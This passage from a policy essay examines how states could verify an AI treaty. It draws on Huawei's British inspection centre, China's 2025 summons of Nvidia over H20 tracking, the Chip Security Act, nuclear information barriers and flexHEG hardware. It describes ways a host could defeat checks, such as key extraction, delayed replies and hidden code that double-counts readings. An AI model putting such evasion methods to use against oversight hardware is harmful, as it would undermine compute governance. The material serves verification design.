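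A and B would do better to prevent the vendor from changing the recorder without their consent. If updates needed the approval of both states, one government could not change the recorder just by giving the vendor an order. The inspectors' findings would then apply for as long as the approved version was in use.

### Did inspection work?

The Banbury centre is arguably the most productive publicly documented inspection of a distrusted vendor. The law firm Skadden (2019) described the centre's report that year as the most detailed public account by any national government of security concerns about Huawei's products. Operators learned of hundreds of flaws, and Huawei repaired many of them. By contrast, the Swiss army's specialists had studied a Crypto AG machine for about a year without reaching a conclusion. The British inspectors had the source code, a permanent staff and the right to keep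 asking questions.

The inspections supported a limited degree of trust in Huawei, and Britain restricted the company's role to match. In January 2020, after two damning reports, the government still accepted Huawei for about a third of the outer 5G network, on condition that the inspection centre continued its work. In July it still allowed purchases of Huawei's fibre broadband equipment for a transitional period, because excluding the company would have left operators with only one large supplier. Critics can reply that ten years of inspections did not make Huawei trusted, and that no result could have done so, since a bad report confirmed the suspicions and a clean one might have meant only that the backdoor was well hidden. There is a lot of truth in this, but it overlooks the limited way Britain used the inspections.

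A and B would find it harder to limit the damage in this way. Britain could give most of a network to other suppliers, but if a data centre has a single recorder, all the evidence of compliance comes from it. A and B would need a second recorder from another vendor, or some other independent check, to get the protection Britain got from its 35 per cent cap.

### High-risk suppliers in EU law

The EU began in 2020 by advising its members to restrict high-risk suppliers in 5G networks, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 had used their powers to do so. That month the European Commission declared that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, posed materially higher risks than other suppliers. Member countries continued to set their own policies. In 2024 Germany agreed with its operators to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In August 2025 Spain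 cancelled a €10 million contract to put Huawei equipment in a network used by universities and research centres.

The Commission's proposal of January 2026 would make restrictions on high-risk suppliers binding and bar these suppliers from EU cybersecurity certificates. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove the suppliers' equipment from key parts of the network after the EU published a list of them. The same framework could extend to other critical sectors, such as energy and transport. It explicitly targets non-technical risks, including the influence of a foreign government.

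Huawei objected that the EU should judge suppliers on evidence and technical standards, not their country of origin. In March 2019 it had opened a transparency centre in Brussels where customers could examine its source code. Under the proposal, their findings would not be enough to take a Chinese company off the list if the EU's concern was the Chinese government's power over it.

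## Nvidia's H20 chip and the dispute over built-in tracking

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia, an American company and the leading designer of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Western governments had made much the same objection to Huawei and Kaspersky. Nvidia had created the H20 for Chinese customers and limited its performance to satisfy American export rules.

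The CAC based its case largely on a control mechanism that American lawmakers wanted to add to exported chips to check each chip's location. The lawmakers wanted to curb smuggling, but Beijing saw the mechanism as a way into Chinese data centres for a foreign government.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States bars sales of its most powerful AI chips to China, but some still get there through other countries. In early May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, described a possible technical fix. According to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*, a chip would exchange signals with a secure server, which would use the reply time to work out what country the chip was in. The chip would stop working if it wasn't authorised to be there. Foster admitted that disabling chips remotely would be technically difficult. Locating them seemed easier, and Reuters reported that Google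 already tracked its own AI chips for security.

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). It would have required companies such as Nvidia to build location checking into their chips before exporting them. The bill left out Foster's idea of disabling chips.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department could therefore accept periodic audits at the buyer's premises instead of signals from the chip. It would also have a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the 2025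 text. Companies would have to report signs of tampering and any check that failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so some audits should be random or at very short notice. The same would be true of data centre visits under a treaty.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

In the signal-based version, a server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature and measures the time t between sending the number and receiving the reply.

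No signal travels faster than light, so in that time it can cover a total distance of at most ct, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The signal has to go there and back, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ ct/2.

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds, then

d ≤ 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. But a government that wanted to cheat could build a chain of radio links, whose signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light. A cautious inspector would therefore use the larger limit, which assumes the full speed of light.

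Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip must reply within 10 milliseconds. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, needs at least 3 milliseconds to reply through fibre, which leaves 7 for cable detours and processing. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would miss the limit because the round trip takes more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

A slow reply proves very little, because the network may just be busy. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer, because the signal cannot travel any faster and the number is new each time, which prevents the smuggler from preparing the answer in advance.

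The method has several weaknesses:

- It is less useful near a border. To show that a chip is within 100 km, the server needs a reply in less than 0.7 milliseconds, and ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time.
- It locates the private key, which may not be in the chip any more. Someone who extracted the key, as Thomas Roche did with Infineon's security chips, could put it in a computer near the server and move the chip elsewhere.
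- It does not identify the user. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet would not affect the result. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that these timing checks have been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. This is good evidence that the basic idea works, though a demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how well the checks would withstand a government trying to defeat them.

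In principle, a location check is very different from a kill switch. The check only requires the chip to sign numbers, not to accept commands or reveal what it is computing. But the chip's owner cannot easily confirm that the signing circuit does nothing else, and both features require connecting the chip to a server outside the owner's control.

### The summons and the evidence

China's Ministry of State Security had already warned on social media on 21 July 2025 that some foreign-made chips might have deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive positions use domestic ones. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern".

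The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates its short statement, which gives the following grounds:

- Nvidia's chips had recently turned out to have serious security problems, which the CAC did not describe.
- American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips.
- American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already "mature".

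The CAC cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and told Nvidia to explain the risks of the H20 and submit supporting documents. Such a summons can lead to a formal security review, though it is not a penalty under Chinese law. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after it began. Operators of critical infrastructure in China then had to stop buying Micron's products.

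Only the first ground concerned a fault that Nvidia's chips might already have, and it was the vaguest. The second concerned a bill that had not become law. The third was ambiguous, since a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. In *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025), Caixin took the CAC to mean that tracking and shutdown technologies were built into the H20, which goes further than the translated statement. The CAC did not name the experts or publish a test, a circuit or any suspicious code.

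Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, added that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers". He contrasted them with optional software that customers control and install knowingly. Nvidia did not publish the H20's design, so outsiders could not check its denial either. Even with the design, they would have struggled to show that the chips in Chinese data centres matched it.

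The CAC's evidence was therefore weak, but its concern was reasonable. Even if the H20 lacked the feature in July 2025, a US law could make Nvidia add it to later chips, or perhaps to existing ones through an update. Western governments had used the same kind of argument, about what a government could later order a company to do, when they banned Huawei and Kaspersky.

### What China did about purchases

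Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The following month the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

Beijing later relaxed its position. President Trump agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy it, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Reuters described the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against support for its own industry.

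Chinese officials would probably not have let leading companies depend on a stronger Nvidia chip if they had been sure that Nvidia built remote shutdown into its chips. They may have used the accusation partly to help domestic manufacturers or to gain leverage in trade talks. American officials had also irritated people in China by describing the H20 as an outdated product that could slow Huawei's growth there. But the suspicion may still have been sincere. A government can accept the risk of using a chip in a company's chatbot business but refuse the same chip for its ministries, just as Britain allowed Huawei in the outer part of its 5G network but not in the core.

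Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 chips in China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its most recent quarter.

### From a bill to the defence bill

Huizenga offered the Chip Security Act as an addition to the 2025 defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, but it did not become law that year. The amendment's opening lines were unlikely to reassure Beijing, because they call for American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide and so advance the foreign policy and national security aims of the United States and its allies.

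The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology supported the act, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argued that it would make American chip companies more competitive, though tracking firms may also expect business from it.

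The industry was right that nobody had tested such a system on millions of chips whose owners had reason to defeat it. This is less convincing as a reason not to try, because the law would allow audits as well as signals and would limit the first requirements to what was feasible. The objection was weakened further on 12 November 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported Foster's statement that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could carry out the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

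Foster co-sponsors the bill and admits that Nvidia put nothing in writing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster's account is still plausible, because Nvidia had already announced software that could do part of the tracking.

By July 2026, Senate leaders were preparing to include the act in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills restricting chip exports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to it have a good chance of becoming law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

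Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the additions to the defence bill on 3 December. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on it within days.

### Nvidia's own monitoring software

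Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Reuters reported at the time that the service could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said the service could not disable chips and that customers would install the software themselves.

Over about a year and a half, the company's position on tracking changed considerably:

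| Date | What Nvidia said or did about locating its chips |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Said that it could not track its products after selling them |
| December 2025 | Confirmed that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country chips were in |
| October 2026 | Would not say directly whether the software could prevent smuggling |
| 30 November 2026 | Announced that it would require some foreign customers to use it |

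The new requirement covers companies based outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing, known as "neoclouds". Fleet Intelligence will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS. A service that Nvidia had offered for customers' convenience became part of American export enforcement in under a year, before Congress had passed any law requiring it.

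None of this contradicts what Nvidia told the CAC in 2025. Software that a customer knowingly installs is not a backdoor, and reporting a location is not remote control. But anyone in Beijing who expected Nvidia to help the US government track its chips would now feel vindicated.

### Suspicion from Washington

American politicians have questioned Nvidia's loyalty too. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public about smuggling, which he denied.

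Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. He told the senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed has said that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. The episode is a reason to keep physical inspections alongside electronic checks, because an inspector can notice when a host is reluctant to show equipment.

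US officials have also accused a former Megaspeed executive, whom Huang knew, of having links to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the allegation, which remains unproven. Huang told the senators that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information. He said he does not believe she worked for Chinese intelligence and that the US government had never warned him about her, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

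Huang resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials, which it said gave it confidence that his return posed no risk to national security. An independent investigation is still examining reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. In his opening statement, Scott asked whether such companies could handle America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

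A vendor is not neutral just because both governments suspect it. Steps that might reassure one government can alarm the other. Consulting US officials about the chief executive may have satisfied Washington, but it gives China another reason to doubt Nvidia's independence. If A and B needed a vendor for their recorder, they would have to find one that neither government could supervise in this way, or depend less on the vendor's loyalty.

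### Imposed checks and agreed ones

The H20 dispute supports an argument against adding location checks to exported chips. If the United States uses these checks to keep chips away from China, Chinese officials may see every check on a chip as an American weapon and be harder to persuade to accept one under a treaty. Chinese companies would have another reason to buy domestic chips, which an American law doesn't cover. Smugglers and their engineers could also spend years learning to deceive the checks before any treaty existed.

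The CAC's summons is some evidence for this, since the CAC was objecting to something that had only been proposed. But China already wanted to replace American chips for other reasons, and it approved the H200 while Congress was still considering the act. The damage therefore seems limited so far, though it might grow if the United States added remote shutdown.

Supporters of the act deny this. The fact sheet *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill prohibits backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The wording it cites only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring certain features. That is weaker than a ban, because a vendor could still add them voluntarily or under another law. Foster has said that he intends to propose such a law next year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Accepting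 location checks could therefore be a state's first step towards depending on a licence that Washington could withdraw.

Supporters of checks on chips can answer that open, optional or jointly specified mechanisms are fundamentally different from those imposed by one government. This is largely true, but openness, optionality and joint specification solve different problems.

An open design would let Chinese experts see that the circuit only signs numbers, and proposals for treaty hardware take this idea further. But publishing a design does not determine who receives the results or who can change the firmware. An optional check protects the owner only while it stays optional, and Nvidia's neocloud customers have recently found that this can change quickly. A treaty also could not rely on a check that the host could switch off at any time.

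Joint specification addresses China's main objection most directly. States A and B could use the same timing test as in the American proposal, but each would run its own servers and receive the same results. Any change to the firmware would need both states' approval, and the agreed design would have no shutdown command, so neither state could lawfully turn the location check into a kill switch by itself. A hidden kill switch would still be possible, especially if a company from A designed the chip. That is a good reason to put agreed checks in a simple separate device where possible, though such a device cannot prove where a particular chip is unless the device and chip are securely attached.

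Even an imposed tracking system might help to verify a later treaty. The March 2026 text allows the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly for that reason. The record would give inspectors a starting point for finding large data centres abroad. But it would belong to the United States and omit chips made and used in China, so Beijing would probably want to check it against its own records.

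## Measuring equipment in nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, spent decades trying to agree on instruments for inspecting each other's nuclear weapons. A warhead's radiation carries information about its materials and their arrangement, so an instrument good enough to confirm that a warhead is genuine could also help inspectors steal its design.

For every device, the host had to be sure that it leaked no secrets, and the inspector had to be sure that its readings were true. Researchers call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's "authentication" (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). The host's own engineers carry out this certification, without an outside certifier.

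The host's check of the device conflicts with the inspector's. The host wants to take the device apart before it comes near a warhead, perhaps without the inspector in the room. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls this a prime opportunity for tampering. The inspector wants to study the device after the measurement, but by then it may contain secret readings that the host cannot let out of the building.

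### What inspectors actually used

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Parts of the two missiles looked much alike, so the treaty let American inspectors live beside the factory and check what came out of its gate, an arrangement called portal monitoring. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah.

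Much of the equipment used by American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk was simple. They had scales, cameras and instruments for measuring the size of passing loads, and they could ignore anything too small to hold a banned missile. The most advanced device was an X-ray machine for railway wagons, which showed enough of a missile for inspectors to measure one of its stages. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two governments still disagreed about how the machine should operate. The governments settled the dispute, and American inspectors remained at Votkinsk until 2009, in the later years under a different treaty.

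At missile bases, inspectors also used neutron detectors. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their neutrons formed different patterns.

Under the New START treaty of 2010, according to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors could only count neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. An inspecting country that supplied its own counters had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling them with the inspectors present. It also stored them between inspections. Inspectors then tested the counters by holding a radioactive source near the detector to see whether the count rose. They did almost nothing to check whether anyone had altered the software.

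That was tolerable because a neutron count reveals little and the treaty did not depend heavily on it. Treaties also reduced the need for instruments by requiring states to make certain weapons easy to tell apart, or to open roofs so that satellites could see missiles (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). New START, which expired in February 2026 (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026), counted deployed strategic warheads but not those in storage. Stored warheads have no missile attached for inspectors to count, so under a treaty that covered them, inspectors would probably have to measure the warheads themselves.

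### A red or green light

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to do this with an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a sealed processor compares the reading with an agreed threshold, and the only output is a red or green light.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. According to a press release from the IAEA (2001), they wanted a way for the agency to verify material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, a paper by experts from all three parties, set out what the device had to confirm:

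- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

Finding the mass of plutonium takes two measurements. Most of the neutrons come from plutonium-240, so counting them gives an estimate of its mass, and the gamma rays give the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. If the neutron count indicates 0.12 kg of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, there is about 0.12 / 0.06 = 2 kg of plutonium-239, or 2.12 kg in all. If the threshold is 2 kg, the light turns green. It would also turn green for 4 kg, so the inspector does not learn the exact amount.

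The device kept secret readings only in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone opened the device during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cut the power. The device also had an open mode, in which the inspector could measure harmless samples and see all the data.

American laboratories built two prototypes, which they demonstrated in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Finding the causes took a long time because secure mode also hid the information engineers needed to diagnose the faults. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host see error codes, through a one-way connection that would prevent it from sending anything back into the device.

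By autumn 2002, new governments in Washington and Moscow had decided to end the Trilateral Initiative. They declared it a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but no negotiations took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. The technical work continued for some years. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, record that the United States paid for a final version, which the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built.

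VNIIEF demonstrated this device, the AVNG, to American observers in the closed city of Sarov in June 2009. According to *AVNG system objectives and concept*, it used the same three tests, with a mass threshold of 2 kg. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, reports that the observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed events by telephone and watched a video of the morning's work each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave, then looked for the wave in the recording. Each day they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear on camera.

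The AVNG's designers tried to make the open mode a fair test of the secure one. The device had two computers, and only the control computer received the signal that an item was secret. No data could pass from it to the measurement computer, which therefore had to treat secret and harmless items alike. This is a good precaution, but it does not rule out a backdoor that responds to the radiation itself. For instance, a host could trigger the backdoor by putting a small source with an unusual combination of gamma rays in the container.

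Thron and colleagues thought authentication would generally have to rely on many layers of evidence and would never reach certainty. The demonstration was more convincing because the Americans knew the design well and had helped develop it. But Russia had built the device, made the plutonium samples and operated the camera.

### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire any, so a leak would have both exposed secrets and breached the treaty. The two countries avoided this problem during development by using no secret information.

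Norway and the United Kingdom built a portable, battery-powered information barrier from ordinary commercial parts and published its circuit plans and software. It checked only the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The team then improved the analysis and tested the device again on standard samples in 2014. By 2015 the device worked in the laboratory, but the team was still considering how to interpret its results on an object whose contents were unknown.

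In a 2010 exercise, British staff played the host, "Torland", and Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania", who visited a mock weapons store to plan how they would use a detector there. For security reasons, the host would not explain how the warhead containers were built. The inspectors could not judge whether their seals would hold, or whether something in the container or the building might cause a false reading, and they left without a suitable plan. An AI recorder would have the same problem, because even a device that has not been tampered with can give a false result if the host controls everything connected to it.

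Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that a host would allow near secret items and whose results an inspector would trust. Engineers had met each condition separately but had not met both at once.

### Choosing at random

One way to avoid the conflict between the two checks is to build several identical units. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes some of the others home to dismantle. Those units have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secret information, and the host can keep or destroy the one used for the measurement. The host can also dismantle a few units to look for hidden transmitters.

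Suppose there are ten units, the host has secretly rigged two, and the inspector opens three. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (8/10)(7/9)(6/8) ≈ 53%.

That may not sound like much, but escaping detection is not enough for the host. The inspector must also happen to choose a rigged unit for the measurement. The chance of that is 2/10. One rigged unit then remains among the other nine, and the inspector misses it with probability (8/9)(7/8)(6/7) = 2/3. The host's cheating therefore succeeds only 2/10 × 2/3 ≈ 13% of the time. Rigging more units does not help:

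| Units rigged out of ten | Chance that the inspector finds one | Chance that the inspector uses a rigged unit and finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |

If the inspector opened all nine remaining units, the host could succeed only if it had rigged exactly one unit and the inspector had picked that one, a one-in-ten chance. A state that expects serious consequences for being caught would probably not accept those odds.

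The calculation assumes that an inspector who opens a rigged unit will recognise it as rigged. That is reasonable for an extra transmitter, but not for a hardware trojan that changes only the dopants in a few transistors. Random choice also does not protect against a design weakness that all ten units share. It works best with devices simple enough for inspectors to understand completely.

### Old chips, and no chips

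Kütt and Glaser built such a device from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors. The chip's age also makes a backdoor for defeating a warhead inspection unlikely, because a saboteur would have had to plant it in the 1970s, before anyone had designed the inspection.

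The device compares an object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An American template system called TRIS uses only 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). The United States has used a forerunner of TRIS since 1994 to identify plutonium components at its Pantex weapons plant, where no rival has to trust the result.

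Kütt and Glaser's program sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in range i and Tᵢ is the count in the template. If the template has 400 counts in one range and the measurement has 440, that range adds 40²/400 = 4 to the total. The larger the total, the less the object resembles the template. The researchers made 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little caesium nearby. With a limit of 100 for χ², the program could clearly tell the two apart. A measurement at a realistic distance from a warhead would take two to three minutes.

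The researchers had to add new circuit boards to the prototype's old hardware to supply the detector with high voltage and digitise its signals. Inspectors would also need to confirm that a chip marked "6502" really was a 6502. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate X-ray microscopy for this, which should be much easier with the 6502's large transistors than with modern ones.

Kowitt and colleagues went further and built a measuring circuit without a processor. They shone neutrons through uranium plates and timed when the neutrons arrived. Slower neutrons arrive later, and different forms of uranium absorb neutrons of different speeds, so the circuit could tell the forms apart by counting only the neutrons that arrived in two narrow periods. About 500 separate components, such as resistors and transistors, did the timing and counting, and a row of small lights showed the total. The circuit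 distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead part, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

Inspectors could X-ray or cut open every component. Only 15 components handle the detector's raw signal, so the host knows where to look for leaks. The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to hide the warhead's properties from anyone who sees the final counts. An earlier paper on this technique, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), states that such a foil protects most of the useful information but not necessarily all.

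Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a component in the factory or during shipping, and that they did not examine the detector, its power supply or the neutron generator for tampering. But their circuit is good evidence that a useful measurement can need very little electronics. The idea of hiding secrets by physical means has also attracted interest outside the West, and they cite a recent study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on it.

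### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

Information barriers record a secret and are meant to keep it from leaking. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a comparison that would never record the secret. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

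The host shines neutrons through a warhead onto a grid of bubble detectors, small containers in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The bubbles would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior, but the host has secretly preloaded the detectors with the reverse of the picture a genuine warhead would produce.

Suppose both sides agree that each detector should end up with 1,000 bubbles. A genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 800 reach another, so the host preloads them with 700 and 200 bubbles. After the measurement both contain about 1,000, and the inspector sees a uniform grid that reveals nothing. If a fake lets 500 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector ends up with 1,200 bubbles. Chance variation is only about √1,000 ≈ 32, so the extra 200 are obvious.

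A dishonest host could prepare a grid to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares several grids in advance, and the inspector decides at the last moment which grid to use with which warhead. If the host has one genuine warhead and one fake, each with a matching grid, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of mismatching them and exposing the difference. After five rounds with freshly prepared grids, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent.

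*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) showed experimentally that bubble detectors can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors contained no electronics, so there was no processor to rig. Philippe and d'Errico later made passive sensors, described in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020), that are meant to produce trustworthy data without trusted electronics.

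A panel at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal and found several practical problems. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the method shows only that objects are the same. The objects could all be empty containers, so the inspector still needs one warhead that is certainly genuine. Choosing it from a deployed missile might help, but someone would have to guard it between inspections.

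Failures can also expose the host's secrets. If the neutron source broke down before the measurement began, the grid would still hold the secret picture in reverse, as the host had loaded it. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal its edges. For the same reason, the host could not safely show that the equipment rejects fakes, a test any inspector would want. The panel suggested destroying the picture by pouring all the bubbles together before counting them, but was not sure that even this would protect everything.

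The panel did like the inspector's last-minute choice, and thought it could be useful with other kinds of detector. This choice gives the inspector some control over the test even if the host owns all the equipment. A and B could do the same with an AI recorder by letting the inspector decide, after the host has finished preparing, which machines or records to examine.

### Can anyone prove that a device is clean?

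People who work on AI verification often cite this history as a warning. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* states that nuclear researchers failed for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. It quotes an unnamed review as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

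The nuclear literature largely supports this. Kütt and Glaser's 2019 conclusion does, and Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2024 that authentication "remains an open problem in arms control". In 2026, Kowitt and colleagues still considered it impossible to confirm that a chip with millions of transistors, each about 50 nanometres across, contains no undeclared circuits.

However, the German team that checked chips with an electron microscope found every change down to the 40-nanometre generation. Such inspections, combined with random selection, could make tampering very risky for the host, though they would not rule out a backdoor in the design itself.

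Vavrek and colleagues offer another partial remedy, which tests a whole device without opening it. Before handing the device over, the inspector runs it with a secret series of random settings and records the results. When the device comes back, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences larger than chance would explain. In one of their test attacks, hidden code counted 10 per cent of the gamma rays twice during inspection hours, which would let a host remove a tenth of the material from each warhead. The attack left the device's analysis program unchanged, so comparing that program's hash would have missed it. The repeated series exposed this attack and a second one.

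This is a sensible check on a device that the host has held for a month, but it can only detect changes made after the first series. A backdoor triggered by one secret number would almost certainly remain inactive during both series.

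## Checking AI data centres without mutually trusted chips

Nuclear arms control has lacked electronics that both sides trust. In response, some engineers designing checks for AI data centres hope to build a mutually trusted device, with more openness and supervision than arms controllers had. Others want each state to rely only on its own chips.

### A guard for every AI chip

The most detailed proposal for a shared device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it and sign statements about it. If many such processors combined their records, a state could show that it had trained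 a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount.

If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, so the host cannot use an altered device to sign false statements. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

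States could also have the processor enforce rules, for example by refusing to start a large training run without a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest the processor might block the AI chip unless the processor received a software update every three months or so. This would spread security fixes, but if every update needed approval from both A and B, either could stop the other's data centres by withholding approval. A and B could avoid this by using the processor only for checking, an option Petrie and colleagues also describe.

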